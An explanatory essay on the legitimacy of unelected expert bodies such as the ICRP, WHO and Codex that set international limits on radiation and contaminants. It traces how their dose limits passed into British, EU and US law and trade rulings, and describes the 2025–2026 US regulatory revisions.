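# The legitimacy of unelected expert bodies that set international risk limits

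## The expert bodies, their numbers and the meaning of legitimacy

Unelected expert bodies write many of the limits governments place on everyday hazards, such as how much radiation a nuclear plant may give its neighbours or how much arsenic tap water may contain. One of the best known is the limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year on the radiation dose a member of the public may receive from regulated sources such as reactors and waste stores. It comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a private body of specialists that a congress of radiologists founded in 1928 and that is now a charity in England and Wales.

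The ICRP itself chose the public dose limit of 1 mSv a year, according to the history in its 2007 recommendations. In 1956 it set limits equivalent to 5 mSv a year for the public and 50 mSv for workers. At a 1985 meeting in Paris it cut the public limit to 1 mSv, and kept it there in its general recommendations of 1990 and 2007. The ICRP's Main Commission, a governing body of up to thirteen people who are also its only voting members, has the final say on such recommendations. Governments became involved afterwards, when they wrote the limit into their own rules.

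### Who the bodies are

Three organisations do most of the international work on radiation limits. UNSCEAR, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, reviews the science but sets no limits. Its members are states, which send delegations of scientists. According to a United Nations meeting record from 2019, it had 27 member states, 25 of which attended that year's session. Its mandate, according to its website as quoted by GreenFacts, is to assess and report levels and effects of radiation exposure. The UN General Assembly resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* commends the committee for adding to knowledge of radiation's levels, effects and risks.

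The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends international limits on radiation exposure. Its *Governance* describes a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries, with the Main Commission at the top, four standing committees below it and task groups that draft the reports. Main Commission and committee members are volunteers who serve four-year terms, and existing members elect new ones.

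The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, then issues the Basic Safety Standards together with partner bodies in the UN system. According to the ICRP, the IAEA's governing body has decided that these standards must take ICRP recommendations into account. The ICRP's 1977 recommendations led to new Basic Safety Standards in 1982, and its 1990 recommendations led to those of 1996.

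The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a private body modelled on the ICRP, sets exposure limits for radio waves and similar fields, including those from phone masts.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the main convenor of expert bodies on water and food. Its staff assemble guideline groups, which recommend, among other things, limits on contaminants in drinking water. WHO and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) jointly run two other groups that deal with food. JECFA assesses additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, and JMPR assesses pesticide residues. Their scientists serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. Governments then adopt food standards in the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), based on advice from JECFA and JMPR.

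| Body | Who chooses its members | What it issues | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | The UN General Assembly chooses the states; each state chooses its delegation | Reviews of radiation levels and effects | Estimate |
| ICRP | The existing Main Commission | Dose limits and principles of protection | Recommendation |
| IAEA | Governments are the members | Basic Safety Standards | Rule for the IAEA's own work and projects it assists; a model for everyone else |
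| ICNIRP | The existing commission | Exposure limits for radio waves and similar fields | Recommendation |
| WHO guideline groups | WHO staff | Guidelines, including guideline values for water | Recommendation |
| JECFA and JMPR | FAO and WHO | Safe intakes and proposed residue limits | Estimate, with a recommendation attached |
| Codex | Governments are the members | Food standards | Rule that governments agree jointly, though each may decline to apply it |

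### What the numbers mean

Radiation deposits energy in the body, and physicists measure that energy in joules per kilogram of tissue. The same energy does different amounts of damage depending on the type of radiation and on the organ it hits, so the ICRP weights it twice:

E = Σ<sub>T</sub> w<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>R</sub> w<sub>R</sub> D<sub>T,R</sub>

Here D is the energy per kilogram that tissue T absorbs from radiation of type R. The radiation weight w<sub>R</sub> is 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles. The tissue weight w<sub>T</sub> is that tissue's share of the total harm from an even dose to the whole body, so the tissue weights add up to 1. E is the effective dose in sieverts, and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. It is a dose for an average person, since the ICRP averages over both sexes and all ages. UNSCEAR puts the average dose from natural sources at about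 2.4 mSv a year. The public limit of 1 mSv applies to doses beyond this natural background.

A dose limit caps what one person may receive from all regulated sources together. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a page on the ICRP's reference site, calls it the strongest form of restriction on an individual's dose and notes that exceeding one breaks the regulations of most countries. The limit for workers is 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv, and the limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. Neither limit covers the doses patients get from their own treatment or applies during an emergency. Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains to the public that the ICRP separates normal times from accidents and from the recovery after them, and that the 1 mSv limit applies in normal times. The ICRP also asks operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, taking economic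 and societal factors into account, so most people near a well-run plant should receive far less than the limit.

The nearest equivalent in WHO's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality* is the guideline value, the concentration of a substance that poses no significant risk to someone who drinks the water for a lifetime.

The ICRP now bases its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that, below about 100 mSv a year, the added chance of cancer or heritable disease rises in proportion to the dose, and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The added risk is about 5% per sievert, or roughly 5 in 100,000 per millisievert. The ICRP's 1934 recommendations instead implied a safe threshold at about ten times today's limit for workers. By 1954 support for a threshold had weakened, because epidemiologists were finding excess cancers among American radiologists and the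 first signs of excess leukaemia among survivors of the atomic bombs.

That slope also depends on a judgement. Much of the evidence comes from people who received far higher doses, and for solid cancers the ICRP halves the risk found in those people before applying it to low doses. It defends the model as a prudent basis for protection, which is a weaker claim than saying science has shown it to be true. It also warns against multiplying trivial doses by huge populations to estimate deaths.

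### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Under the linear no-threshold model, every limit above zero permits some harm, so somebody has to decide how much to allow. If there were a safe threshold, scientists could look for it and set the limit there. The ICRP concedes that the model leaves no clear line between safe and dangerous, and that the level of protection therefore has to rest on what people deem acceptable.

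Setting a risk limit involves both a risk assessment, which is an estimate of how much harm a given exposure causes, and a tolerability judgement, which is a decision about how much of that harm to accept. For example, it is a risk assessment to say that one millisievert adds about 5 chances in 100,000 of serious harm, and a tolerability judgement to say that a power station may impose that chance on its neighbours every year.

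The limit for workers combines a scientific estimate with a judgment about what is tolerable. According to the Health Physics Society, a professional association for radiation protection, the ICRP decided that a lifetime dose of about 1 sievert was tolerable, which comes to 20 mSv a year. (The division implies fifty working years.) Epidemiologists can say what 1 sievert is likely to do to people, but they cannot measure whether that harm is tolerable.

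*Task Group 114*, the web page of an ICRP group now working on tolerability, traces the ICRP's model of tolerable risk to the 1990 recommendations. The group's poster, *Reasonableness and Tolerability in the System of Radiological Protection* (2025), describes a tolerable risk as one that is bearable in a specific context given society's current values. It adds that no universal numerical value of individual risk separates tolerable risks from the rest.

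WHO's guidelines for drinking water support this. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes, where WHO also assumes no threshold, its guideline values usually aim at no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people who drink the water all their lives. The ICRP's slope implies an added risk of about 350 in 100,000 for someone who received the full 1 mSv every year for seventy years. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the radiation limit covers all regulated sources at once and hardly anybody comes near it, while a guideline value covers a single chemical. The two groups of experts also count harm somewhat differently. But a difference in biology seems unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred.

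In food safety, different bodies mostly handle estimating the risk and setting the limit. JECFA and JMPR estimate, and the governments in Codex decide. The separation is incomplete, because JECFA typically sets an "acceptable daily intake" by dividing the highest dose that did animals no harm by 100, and how much margin to leave depends partly on how cautious one wants to be. In radiation protection, the two tasks are hardly separated at all. The ICRP draws on UNSCEAR's reviews, but it makes its own estimate of the risk and then recommends the limit too. An objection to experts making political choices therefore applies more strongly to the ICRP than to JECFA.

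### Two kinds of authority

The ICRP lacks legal authority, the formal power to make binding decisions and enforce them. That power belongs to parliaments and the regulators they empower, so the ICRP cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. Its charitable objects, as recorded on the Charity Commission's *Governing document* page, leave advice, codes of practice and regulations to national bodies. Yet the ICRP reports that legislation in most countries adheres closely to its recommendations. This is de facto authority, because governments follow the recommendations in practice without being legally obliged to.

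Kanetake (2017), in *Transnational standards in the domestic legal order*, treats this kind of authority as a capacity to induce deference that lasts only as long as others recognise it. It can come from expertise or from the pressure on states to harmonise their rules. It may even grow because the advice looks politically neutral and carries no threat. The drawback, in Kanetake's account, is that the public has few opportunities to influence the standard. Governments may have no formal seat where the experts draft it, and a ministry can adopt it at home without the parliamentary vote that a treaty would need.

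*The hybrid legal-scientific dynamic of transnational scientific institutions* (2015), which takes ICNIRP as one of its cases, argues that such bodies develop partly because modern societies want scientific certainty and few international actors have the power to make rules. The bodies therefore combine scientific work with some rule-making. The article also finds this combination unstable, because such a body has to maintain its standing as both a scientific institution and a quasi-legislator.

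### What it would take to be legitimate

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it has that right. Worldwide use of the 1 mSv limit is good evidence that governments accept the ICRP, but much weaker evidence that they have good reason to, since they might be following it out of habit or because checking its work would take too many resources.

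Buchanan and Keohane understand the right to rule as giving people a reason to comply even with rules they don't approve of. They compare it to joining a club and agreeing to follow its rules. The ICRP is a useful adviser to a radiation regulator that works through the evidence and arrives at a limit of 1 mSv independently. But if the regulator adopts 1 mSv because the ICRP recommended it, the ICRP has exercised authority, and it makes sense to ask what could justify that.

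Political scientists usually judge legitimacy in three ways. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, where the people affected had a say, from output legitimacy, where the results serve them well. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added "throughput" legitimacy, called procedural legitimacy here, which depends on whether the process was open, accountable and fair. Both were writing about the European Union, but the same questions apply to the 1 mSv limit. Did people who live beside a reactor, or their governments, have a say in it? Could outsiders see the reasoning and contest it? Does the limit protect people at a sensible cost? A limit can meet some of these standards and fail others, because the openness of a committee doesn't determine the quality of the limit it sets.

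Buchanan and Keohane propose a more demanding test of legitimacy after rejecting several simpler ones. The consent of states is not enough, because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but weak democracies often have no practical choice but to join an institution, the chain from voter to international official is very long, and people who live elsewhere get no voice. Global democracy would give those people a voice, but there is no global public to vote. So the ICRP's legitimacy can't be settled by pointing out that nobody elected it or that governments follow it voluntarily.

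They instead propose a Complex Standard with three parts. The first is a presumptive requirement that democratic states that respect rights give their ongoing consent. The second is a set of three substantive tests. Minimal moral acceptability requires that the institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit requires that it provide something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would provide significantly more without excessive transition costs. Institutional integrity requires that there be no egregious gap between what the institution professes and what it does. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these tests it passes and the better it passes them.

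The last part concerns information, because outsiders can rarely verify any of this directly. The institution has to explain its controversial decisions in public, release what critics need to judge them, and let people challenge even the terms on which it is held accountable. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where a buyer may reasonably assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet. An institution's legitimacy also depends partly on whether capable outsiders, with interests different from its own, can inspect it.

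They had in mind bodies like the World Trade Organization, which issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them. The ICRP attaches none, so the test needs to be whether governments have good reason to defer to it, rather than whether it may command them. This is a modest change, and Keohane made a comparable one in a later lecture when he adapted the standards to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics.

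With that adjustment, consent falls roughly under input, the demands about information under procedure, and comparative benefit under output. Comparative benefit requires more than good results. Even if a limit protects people well, the ICRP's claim is still in doubt if another feasible arrangement, such as a committee answerable to governments, would have produced a clearly better limit.

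## How expert advice became national law, and when governments depart from it

### A doctors' committee that governments came to rely on

The ICRP began in 1928 as the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, a safety committee for doctors. Radiologists were then suffering burns and cancers from their own equipment, and the committee advised on shielding, distance from the source and hours of exposure. Its members had no government backing. An early *History of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* dates their first numerical limit to 1934. The commission cut that limit by about half in 1950 and later by a further two-thirds.

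Governments adopted these numbers largely because they needed limits and had few alternatives. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, adapted the committee's standards for plants where people handled plutonium and other materials whose health effects were unknown. In 1946 the American national committee on radiation protection replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", implicitly acknowledging that no dose was certainly safe.

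After the war, the United States, Britain and Canada all had atomic industries, and their specialists met three times between 1949 and 1953 to align their radiation limits. Rentetzi, in *The Politics of Radiation Protection*, traces these meetings to informal contacts among scientists. In Rentetzi's account, the governments accepted at the last meeting that nuclear work could not continue without revised standards and an agreed system of international regulation. The ICRP re-formed under its present name in 1950 and extended its work from hospitals to the atomic industry. Lauriston Taylor, the physicist who revived it, also chaired the American national committee.

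Weapons testing then caused a public dispute over radiation limits. In March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the fallout was far below any harmful level. According to Lindee and colleagues, such reassurances prompted scientists, including some who had worked closely with the agency, to challenge its control over expertise. Advice from the countries testing the bombs had lost much of its credibility, so it became an advantage for the ICRP that it belonged to no government. The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR in December 1955, and WHO took the ICRP into official relations the following year.

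Even the scientists who pressed for lower limits considered what users would accept. In the early 1950s Hermann Muller, the geneticist who showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, proposed a permissible dose that he later thought was too high. He explained that he had feared antagonising the people who worked with radiation, who might then have kept ignoring genetic damage altogether.

The IAEA opened in 1957 and needed safety rules for the projects it assisted. In 1960 its Board of Governors decided to base them, as far as possible, on ICRP recommendations, and the agency published the first Basic Safety Standards in 1962. Through these standards, ICRP limits could enter the rules of states that had never dealt with the ICRP.

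Historians and the ICRP explain this rise differently. In its history of the limits, the ICRP stresses new evidence of harm. Lindee and colleagues see a long negotiation among states, UN agencies, unions, trade associations and scientists, in which geopolitical and industrial aims shaped the methods for judging risk, "usually with limited or no input from those exposed". The two accounts are largely compatible. Evidence of cancer at lower doses explains why the limits fell, but not why they stopped falling where they did. Many of the episodes in the historians' volume concern the US Atomic Energy Commission or the IAEA, so the charge of serving a nuclear programme fits those agencies more directly than the ICRP.

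They also leave different impressions of who ended up in charge. Rentetzi argues that the IAEA, primarily a political and diplomatic organisation, took the lead in the field from WHO, the International Labour Organization and the ICRP. For WHO this seems right. Its first director-general, Brock Chisholm, wanted to treat radiation protection as part of a human right to health. Rentetzi, drawing on research by the historian Linda Richards, reports that American risk models prevailed instead, and that the United States could discipline WHO's experts because it was WHO's main funder. The ICRP kept more influence than WHO. The IAEA took charge of the rules, but each edition of the Basic Safety Standards since 1962 has taken its main dose limits from the ICRP.

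### How 20 millisieverts reached British workplaces

In November 1990 the Main Commission cut its limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to the present average of 20 mSv. Researchers had followed the bomb survivors for longer and recalculated their doses, which raised the ICRP's estimate of workers' risk of fatal cancer from about 1.25% per sievert to about 4%.

The estimated risk per unit of dose roughly tripled, while the limit fell by a factor of two and a half. Under the old figures, a worker who received the full 50 mSv faced an estimated added risk of about 6 in 10,000 for each year of work. At 20 mSv under the new figures, the risk was 8 in 10,000. The evidence made a lower limit hard to avoid, but the Main Commission chose how far to lower it.

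The number then passed through three sets of rules before it applied to anyone in a British hospital or power station.

| Step | Who decided | Limit for workers | What elected politicians could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP recommendations, 1990 | The Main Commission | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 mSv in one year | Nothing |
| Basic Safety Standards, 1996 | The IAEA's Board of Governors, with partner bodies | The same | Instruct their country's delegate |
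| Euratom directive, 1996 | Ministers of the EU's member states | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 mSv in one year | Ministers could change the figure; the European Parliament could give an opinion |
| Ionising Radiations Regulations, 1999 | A British minister, on proposals from the Health and Safety Commission | 20 mSv in a calendar year, with the five-year average as an exception | Parliament could reject the regulations whole |

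Euratom is the European treaty organisation for nuclear energy, and its directives oblige member states to change their law. It works directly from ICRP recommendations, so the Basic Safety Standards and the directive each took the same number from the ICRP. The Euratom treaty requires the European Commission to consult a group of scientific experts before it proposes a radiation standard. The Council of ministers then votes on the proposal by qualified majority.

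Elected governments had the most control at that vote. Ministers could have written 15 or 30 mSv into the directive, but a government that wanted a different figure would have had to persuade enough of the others that it knew better than the ICRP and the expert group that had just advised them.

Once the directive was in place, a member state could tighten the limit but not loosen it. The European Court of Justice had confirmed in 1992 that states could set stricter limits, when it ruled against the European Commission, which had sued Belgium for doing so for apprentices and students. Britain used some of this freedom. Its regulations made 20 mSv the normal limit for each calendar year, and an employer who wanted to use the five-year average had to show that the annual limit was impracticable. In 1987, three years before the ICRP acted, Britain's own expert body, the National Radiological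 Protection Board, had advised employers to keep workers' average doses below 15 mSv a year.

Parliament had the weakest role. The regulations took effect unless either House voted to annul them, and members could not amend the figures. The Commons had last annulled such an instrument in 1979.

The last step can be more democratic, as it was in Germany, which put its 20 mSv limit in the Radiation Protection Act of 2017 after the Bundestag debated and passed it. By then, a 2013 Euratom directive had made 20 mSv the normal limit for any single year across the EU, so the deputies could have lowered the limit but not raised it.

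Britain left Euratom in 2020, and its ministers could now propose a higher limit, but they have kept 20 mSv. This is better evidence of the ICRP's de facto authority than Britain's compliance when European law required it, although inertia could also explain why the limit hasn't changed.

### How trade law gave weight to food standards

WHO's advice on water has stayed voluntary. From 1958 WHO published *International Standards for Drinking-Water*, and in 1984 it replaced them with *Guidelines*, which countries could adapt to their own conditions. In 1993 it lowered its value for arsenic from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. The United States kept its limit at 50 until 2006, when a rule issued in 2001 took effect. Bangladesh also kept 50, and millions of people there drank from wells that exceeded even that limit. Neither government had a legal duty to explain why it departed from WHO's advice,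 and the people who drank the water bore the added health risk.

Codex had been adopting food standards since the 1960s, but they too were voluntary until 1995. On 1 January that year, the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) took effect. The agreement governs food safety rules that affect trade.

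The agreement names Codex as the source of international standards for food safety and gives those standards legal effect. Under Article 3.1, governments must base their measures on international standards where these exist. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to a standard counts as necessary to protect health, and WTO panels must presume it lawful. Article 3.3 lets a government aim for more protection if it has a scientific justification, and Article 5 requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. A government that loses a dispute and does not change its rule may face retaliatory tariffs.

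States don't have to adopt Codex standards, but a state that does is presumed to comply with WTO trade rules, while a stricter state may have to defend its science before a WTO panel. Some of WHO's water guidelines gain the same weight indirectly, because the Codex standard for bottled water refers to them for its health limits.

The first big test was a dispute over beef. In 1989 the European Community banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. JECFA had judged that the hormones posed no health risk when farmers used them properly, and in July 1995 Codex adopted standards for five of them by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. (Codex split almost as evenly in 2012 over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner.) The 1995 vote would have had little legal effect a few years earlier, but now the United States and Canada could cite it at the WTO.

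In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the view that a government must conform to Codex or carry the burden of proof from the start. It held that the complaining country must first make a case, and that a state may choose a higher level of protection. The Europeans still lost because they had no risk assessment that supported their ban on hormone-treated beef. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against trade worth 116.8 million dollars a year, and Canada against 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The Europeans kept the ban despite the retaliation, and in 2009 they reached a settlement with the United States that opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef.

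South Korea departed from an international limit and faced much milder consequences. In 2013, after leaks of contaminated water at the Fukushima nuclear plant, it banned all fish from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan complained to the WTO, and a panel found in 2018 that the ban restricted trade more than necessary, because other measures would have kept Korean consumers' radiation dose from food below 1 mSv a year.

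The Appellate Body overturned that finding in 2019 because the panel had in effect judged the ban by the 1 mSv figure alone. Korea also aimed to keep radioactivity in food at ordinary environmental levels and as low as reasonably achievable. It kept its ban without paying compensation. A government can evidently require stricter protection than the usual dose limit provides, if it says so clearly when it defines its goal.

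The threat behind these rulings has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum after the United States blocked new appointments. A losing state can now stall a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

### Lower limits for phone masts

The SPS Agreement does not cover radio waves, so a country that sets limits below ICNIRP's faces no complaint under it. In 1999 the EU's ministers recommended ICNIRP's limits to member states without making them binding, and several European governments chose much lower ones.

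In 2003, Italy set a value of 6 volts per metre for homes, schools and other places where people spend more than four hours a day. ICNIRP's limit for the general public is 61 volts per metre at the frequencies above 2 gigahertz that many phone networks use. Since power rises with the square of the field strength, Italy allowed about a hundredth of the power that ICNIRP did. Switzerland applies values of 4 to 6 volts per metre to each installation near homes and keeps the international limits as a ceiling on total exposure.

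Politicians controlled the exposure limits for mobile networks far more closely than they controlled the radiation limit for workers. In 2018 the upper house of the Swiss parliament refused, by a single vote, to relax the country's limits so that operators could build faster networks.

Limits stricter than ICNIRP's have led to extra masts and slower networks, because operators have to run their antennas at lower power or find more sites. In 2019 Brussels shelved a 5G trial that could not meet the city's limit. Several governments have since relaxed their rules. Poland adopted ICNIRP's values in 2020, Brussels more than doubled its outdoor limit in 2023, and Italy raised its limit from 6 volts per metre to 15 in 2024. Demand for 5G seems a likelier cause than new respect for ICNIRP, whose advice had been available all along. The health benefit of the lower limits is harder to judge, because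 most people's exposure was already far below even the stricter limits.

### Why the United States kept 50 millisieverts

The United States, which has more nuclear reactors than any other country, never adopted the 20 mSv limit for workers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and most uses of radioactive material, was finishing a revision of its rules when the ICRP's 1990 recommendations appeared. According to the background to a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, its 1991 rule adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations and the newer limit of 1 mSv for the public. The NRC kept the limit for workers at 50 mSv, citing its own regulatory experience.

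The NRC was fairly open about how it judged what risk was tolerable. It set the worker limit so that the risk of dying from a cancer caused by radiation at work would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation, a comparison that readers can see and dispute.

In 2008 NRC staff recommended aligning the rules with the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, and in 2012 they asked the agency's commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, to let them prepare a lower dose limit for workers. The commissioners refused, though they allowed work on newer methods of calculating dose. In 2014 the staff asked for public views on the wider revision and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. The staff concluded that most opposed the change, largely because they doubted that its safety benefits justified the cost. The NRC dropped the project in 2016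 and said that the existing rules still gave adequate protection.

This departure has had no legal consequences for the United States, because no treaty obliges it to use 20 mSv and no court can penalise it. Any harm falls on workers. Using the ICRP's overall risk estimate of 5% per sievert, a year at 50 mSv adds a risk of serious harm of about 250 in 100,000, compared with 100 in 100,000 at 20 mSv. Most nuclear workers receive far less than either dose, so the difference matters mainly to the few whose jobs expose them to the most radiation.

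Having its own experts also helps the United States keep its limit of 50 mSv. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), the successor to the committee that Taylor chaired, holds a charter from Congress. In 2018 it reviewed the science and found no change large enough to alter the numerical limits it had recommended in the 1990s, except possibly for the lens of the eye. The NRC regards those limits as consistent with its own. A small country that wanted to keep 50 mSv would have a harder time finding a reputable committee to support it.

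In 2015 the NRC also received three petitions for looser limits. The petitioners asked it to abandon the linear no-threshold model, raise the worker limit to 100 mSv a year, apply the same limit to the public and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. They relied on hormesis, the idea that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative national or international scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

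### The 2025 order and what the regulator did with it

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC also had to consider "determinate" limits, which would draw a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable doses and require little of operators below it. The order calls the linear no-threshold model "flawed", as the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes.

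The Energy Department, which runs its own reactors and laboratories, acted first, removing ALARA from its regulations. The American Institute of Physics reported mixed reactions in Congress and among nuclear experts.

The NRC published its answer in July 2026 and largely sided with the ICRP on the science. It acknowledged that cells repair damaged DNA and adapt to low doses in ways that the linear model doesn't account for. It also explained that studies of people can't settle the question, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and the few extra deaths that a very small dose might cause can't be distinguished from random variation. The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by.

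Determinate limits failed for a related reason. To set a limit below which radiation causes no cancer, the NRC would need evidence of a threshold, and it found no scientific consensus that one exists. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold could be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the American yearly limit for workers. A regulator that took this figure and added a safety margin, as regulators do for skin burns, would set a limit far stricter than the present one, which was not what the White House intended.

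The NRC proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which operators must take specific extra measures as doses pass fixed levels below the limit. In the NRC's view, inspectors and companies had come to apply ALARA by cutting doses wherever possible, rather than wherever reasonable. It pointed out that companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that many spend well above the NRC's own benchmark.

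This complaint has some merit, because "reasonable" is a vague standard to enforce. But the NRC had already heard the same argument about cost when it rejected the petitions in 2021, and it answered that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. Five years later it still accepts that description, but it has changed its judgement of how the rule works in practice, after the order had already directed it towards that conclusion.

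The expected savings are modest. The NRC estimates about $9.5 million a year for industry and just under $1 million for regulators. American reactors generate nearly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even if they received the whole industry saving, it would come to about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The NRC hopes for larger gains that it did not quantify. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large plants but thinks clearer rules could help companies that design smaller reactors move faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Associated Press).

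Nieh has also said repeatedly that the dose limits are not changing. The main limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but the exceptions would grow. ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, cites reporting by the broadcaster NPR that a worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year under a "dose limit extension", as long as the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv. The ICRP's limits are 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv over five. The NRC told a public meeting that it expected companies to use the extension sparingly, for jobs such as refuelling. Existing rules permit some planned exposures above the yearly limit, but with conditions that the NRC now calls burdensome. The proposal would also let operators apply for higher limits for members of the public, case by case.

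Critics objected both that the NRC's proposal went too far and that it did not go far enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind ALARA while removing ALARA. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) quotes a line from the draft analysis in which the NRC acknowledges that the rule would allow more worker exposure, with possible health effects "of unknown magnitude". The America First Policy Institute thought that the NRC had left too much in place, and asked for a time-limited scientific review of whether a threshold or hormesis fits the evidence better.

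The public had little time to comment. The NRC allowed 45 days, and when Senator Patty Murray asked for more, Ho Nieh (2026) replied that the period was sufficient. State attorneys general (2026) complained that the NRC had told others it was "unable" to extend the period, although no law prevented it. The White House had gained a larger role. In a letter to state radiation officials, the NRC (2026) explained that another executive order had placed its rulemaking under presidential regulatory review, which changed how and when it consulted outsiders. People who distrust unelected experts might welcome an elected president's direct intervention in a question of tolerable risk, but workers and plant neighbours gained no comparable influence.

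The treaty position is awkward but probably manageable. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States has joined, requires its parties to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the Basic Safety Standards include the same principle. The NRC argues that its graded approach satisfies both, because operators who follow the prescribed steps will have done what is reasonable. Other parties may disagree, but the convention relies on peer review and provides no penalties, so the likely consequence is criticism at a review meeting.

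The rule was still unfinished when the executive order's deadline of 23 November 2026 passed. In March the NRC had said it was on course to meet that date, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the final radiation rule had slipped to 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order, which concerned the use of government test data in licence applications, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). If the radiation rule takes effect as proposed, the United States will have dropped the ALARA requirement but will still use the ICRP's dose model, its 1985 limit for the public and its 1977 limit for workers.

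## The case for leaving the numbers to independent experts

The NRC kept most of the ICRP's system even under a presidential order to rethink it. Defenders of the ICRP see this staying power as its main achievement, and Daniel Serwer's *Strengthening International Regimes* (2024) gives the fullest account of its sources. Serwer, a former American diplomat who later taught at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a doctorate on the subject in the 1970s and concludes that the radiation regime has "no legal authority but universal legitimacy". Serwer concedes that governments sometimes fail to apply the limits fully, but writes in the blog post *A new book is a joy. Hackers are not* (2024) that the whole world respects them and that their lack of legal authority has made them more resilient.

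Serwer mostly addresses legitimacy in the sociological sense, asking why governments accept the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Serwer first points to an "epistemic community", a group of specialists who share training and standards of evidence and whose advice governments trust. These specialists protect both people's health and the enterprises that use radiation. Serwer considers this a merit because the alternative is usually a fight between industry and its opponents.

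Serwer also credits outside pressure on the experts, arguing that the ICRP and its American counterpart tightened their limits in the 1950s partly because other scientific institutions threatened to take over the job. (The US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council both published reviews of radiation hazards in 1956.) Public pressure grew later. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a Senate subcommittee that the permitted dose to the American public could cause thousands of cancer deaths a year. They wrote to the ICRP's members the next spring. The ICRP did not change its limits, but in 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed design targets for reactors at about a hundredth of the public limit.

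Serwer (2026), in *Epistemic communities*, makes the general point that experts want to base their decisions on scientific data, but that rival institutions, dissenters in their own ranks and public campaigns also influence them. Serwer would extend the model to other risky technologies, including gene editing and artificial intelligence. This defence is narrower than "leave it to the experts", because the experts in this history did best when others pressed them.

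### Competence and distance from governments

The simplest argument for relying on the ICRP is that few people can do its work. Its risk estimates rely heavily on studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody measured the doses those people received, so specialists had to reconstruct each one from where the person was, how much radiation the walls around them blocked and how much the bomb sent through the air. Around 1980, researchers at Livermore found errors in the accepted reconstruction. American and Japanese committees agreed on a replacement in 1986, and a year later two statisticians, Dale Preston and Donald Pierce, worked out what the new doses meant for cancer risk. A parliament could hardly have checked those steps, and an error in any of them could affect the limit.

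This kind of competence qualifies experts to assess a risk, but not to judge how much risk is tolerable. Defenders can answer that the two tasks are hard to separate, since whoever sets a limit has to know how uncertain the risk estimate is and how low a hospital or reactor can keep doses. That is a good reason to involve experts in setting the limit, but a weaker reason to let them set it alone.

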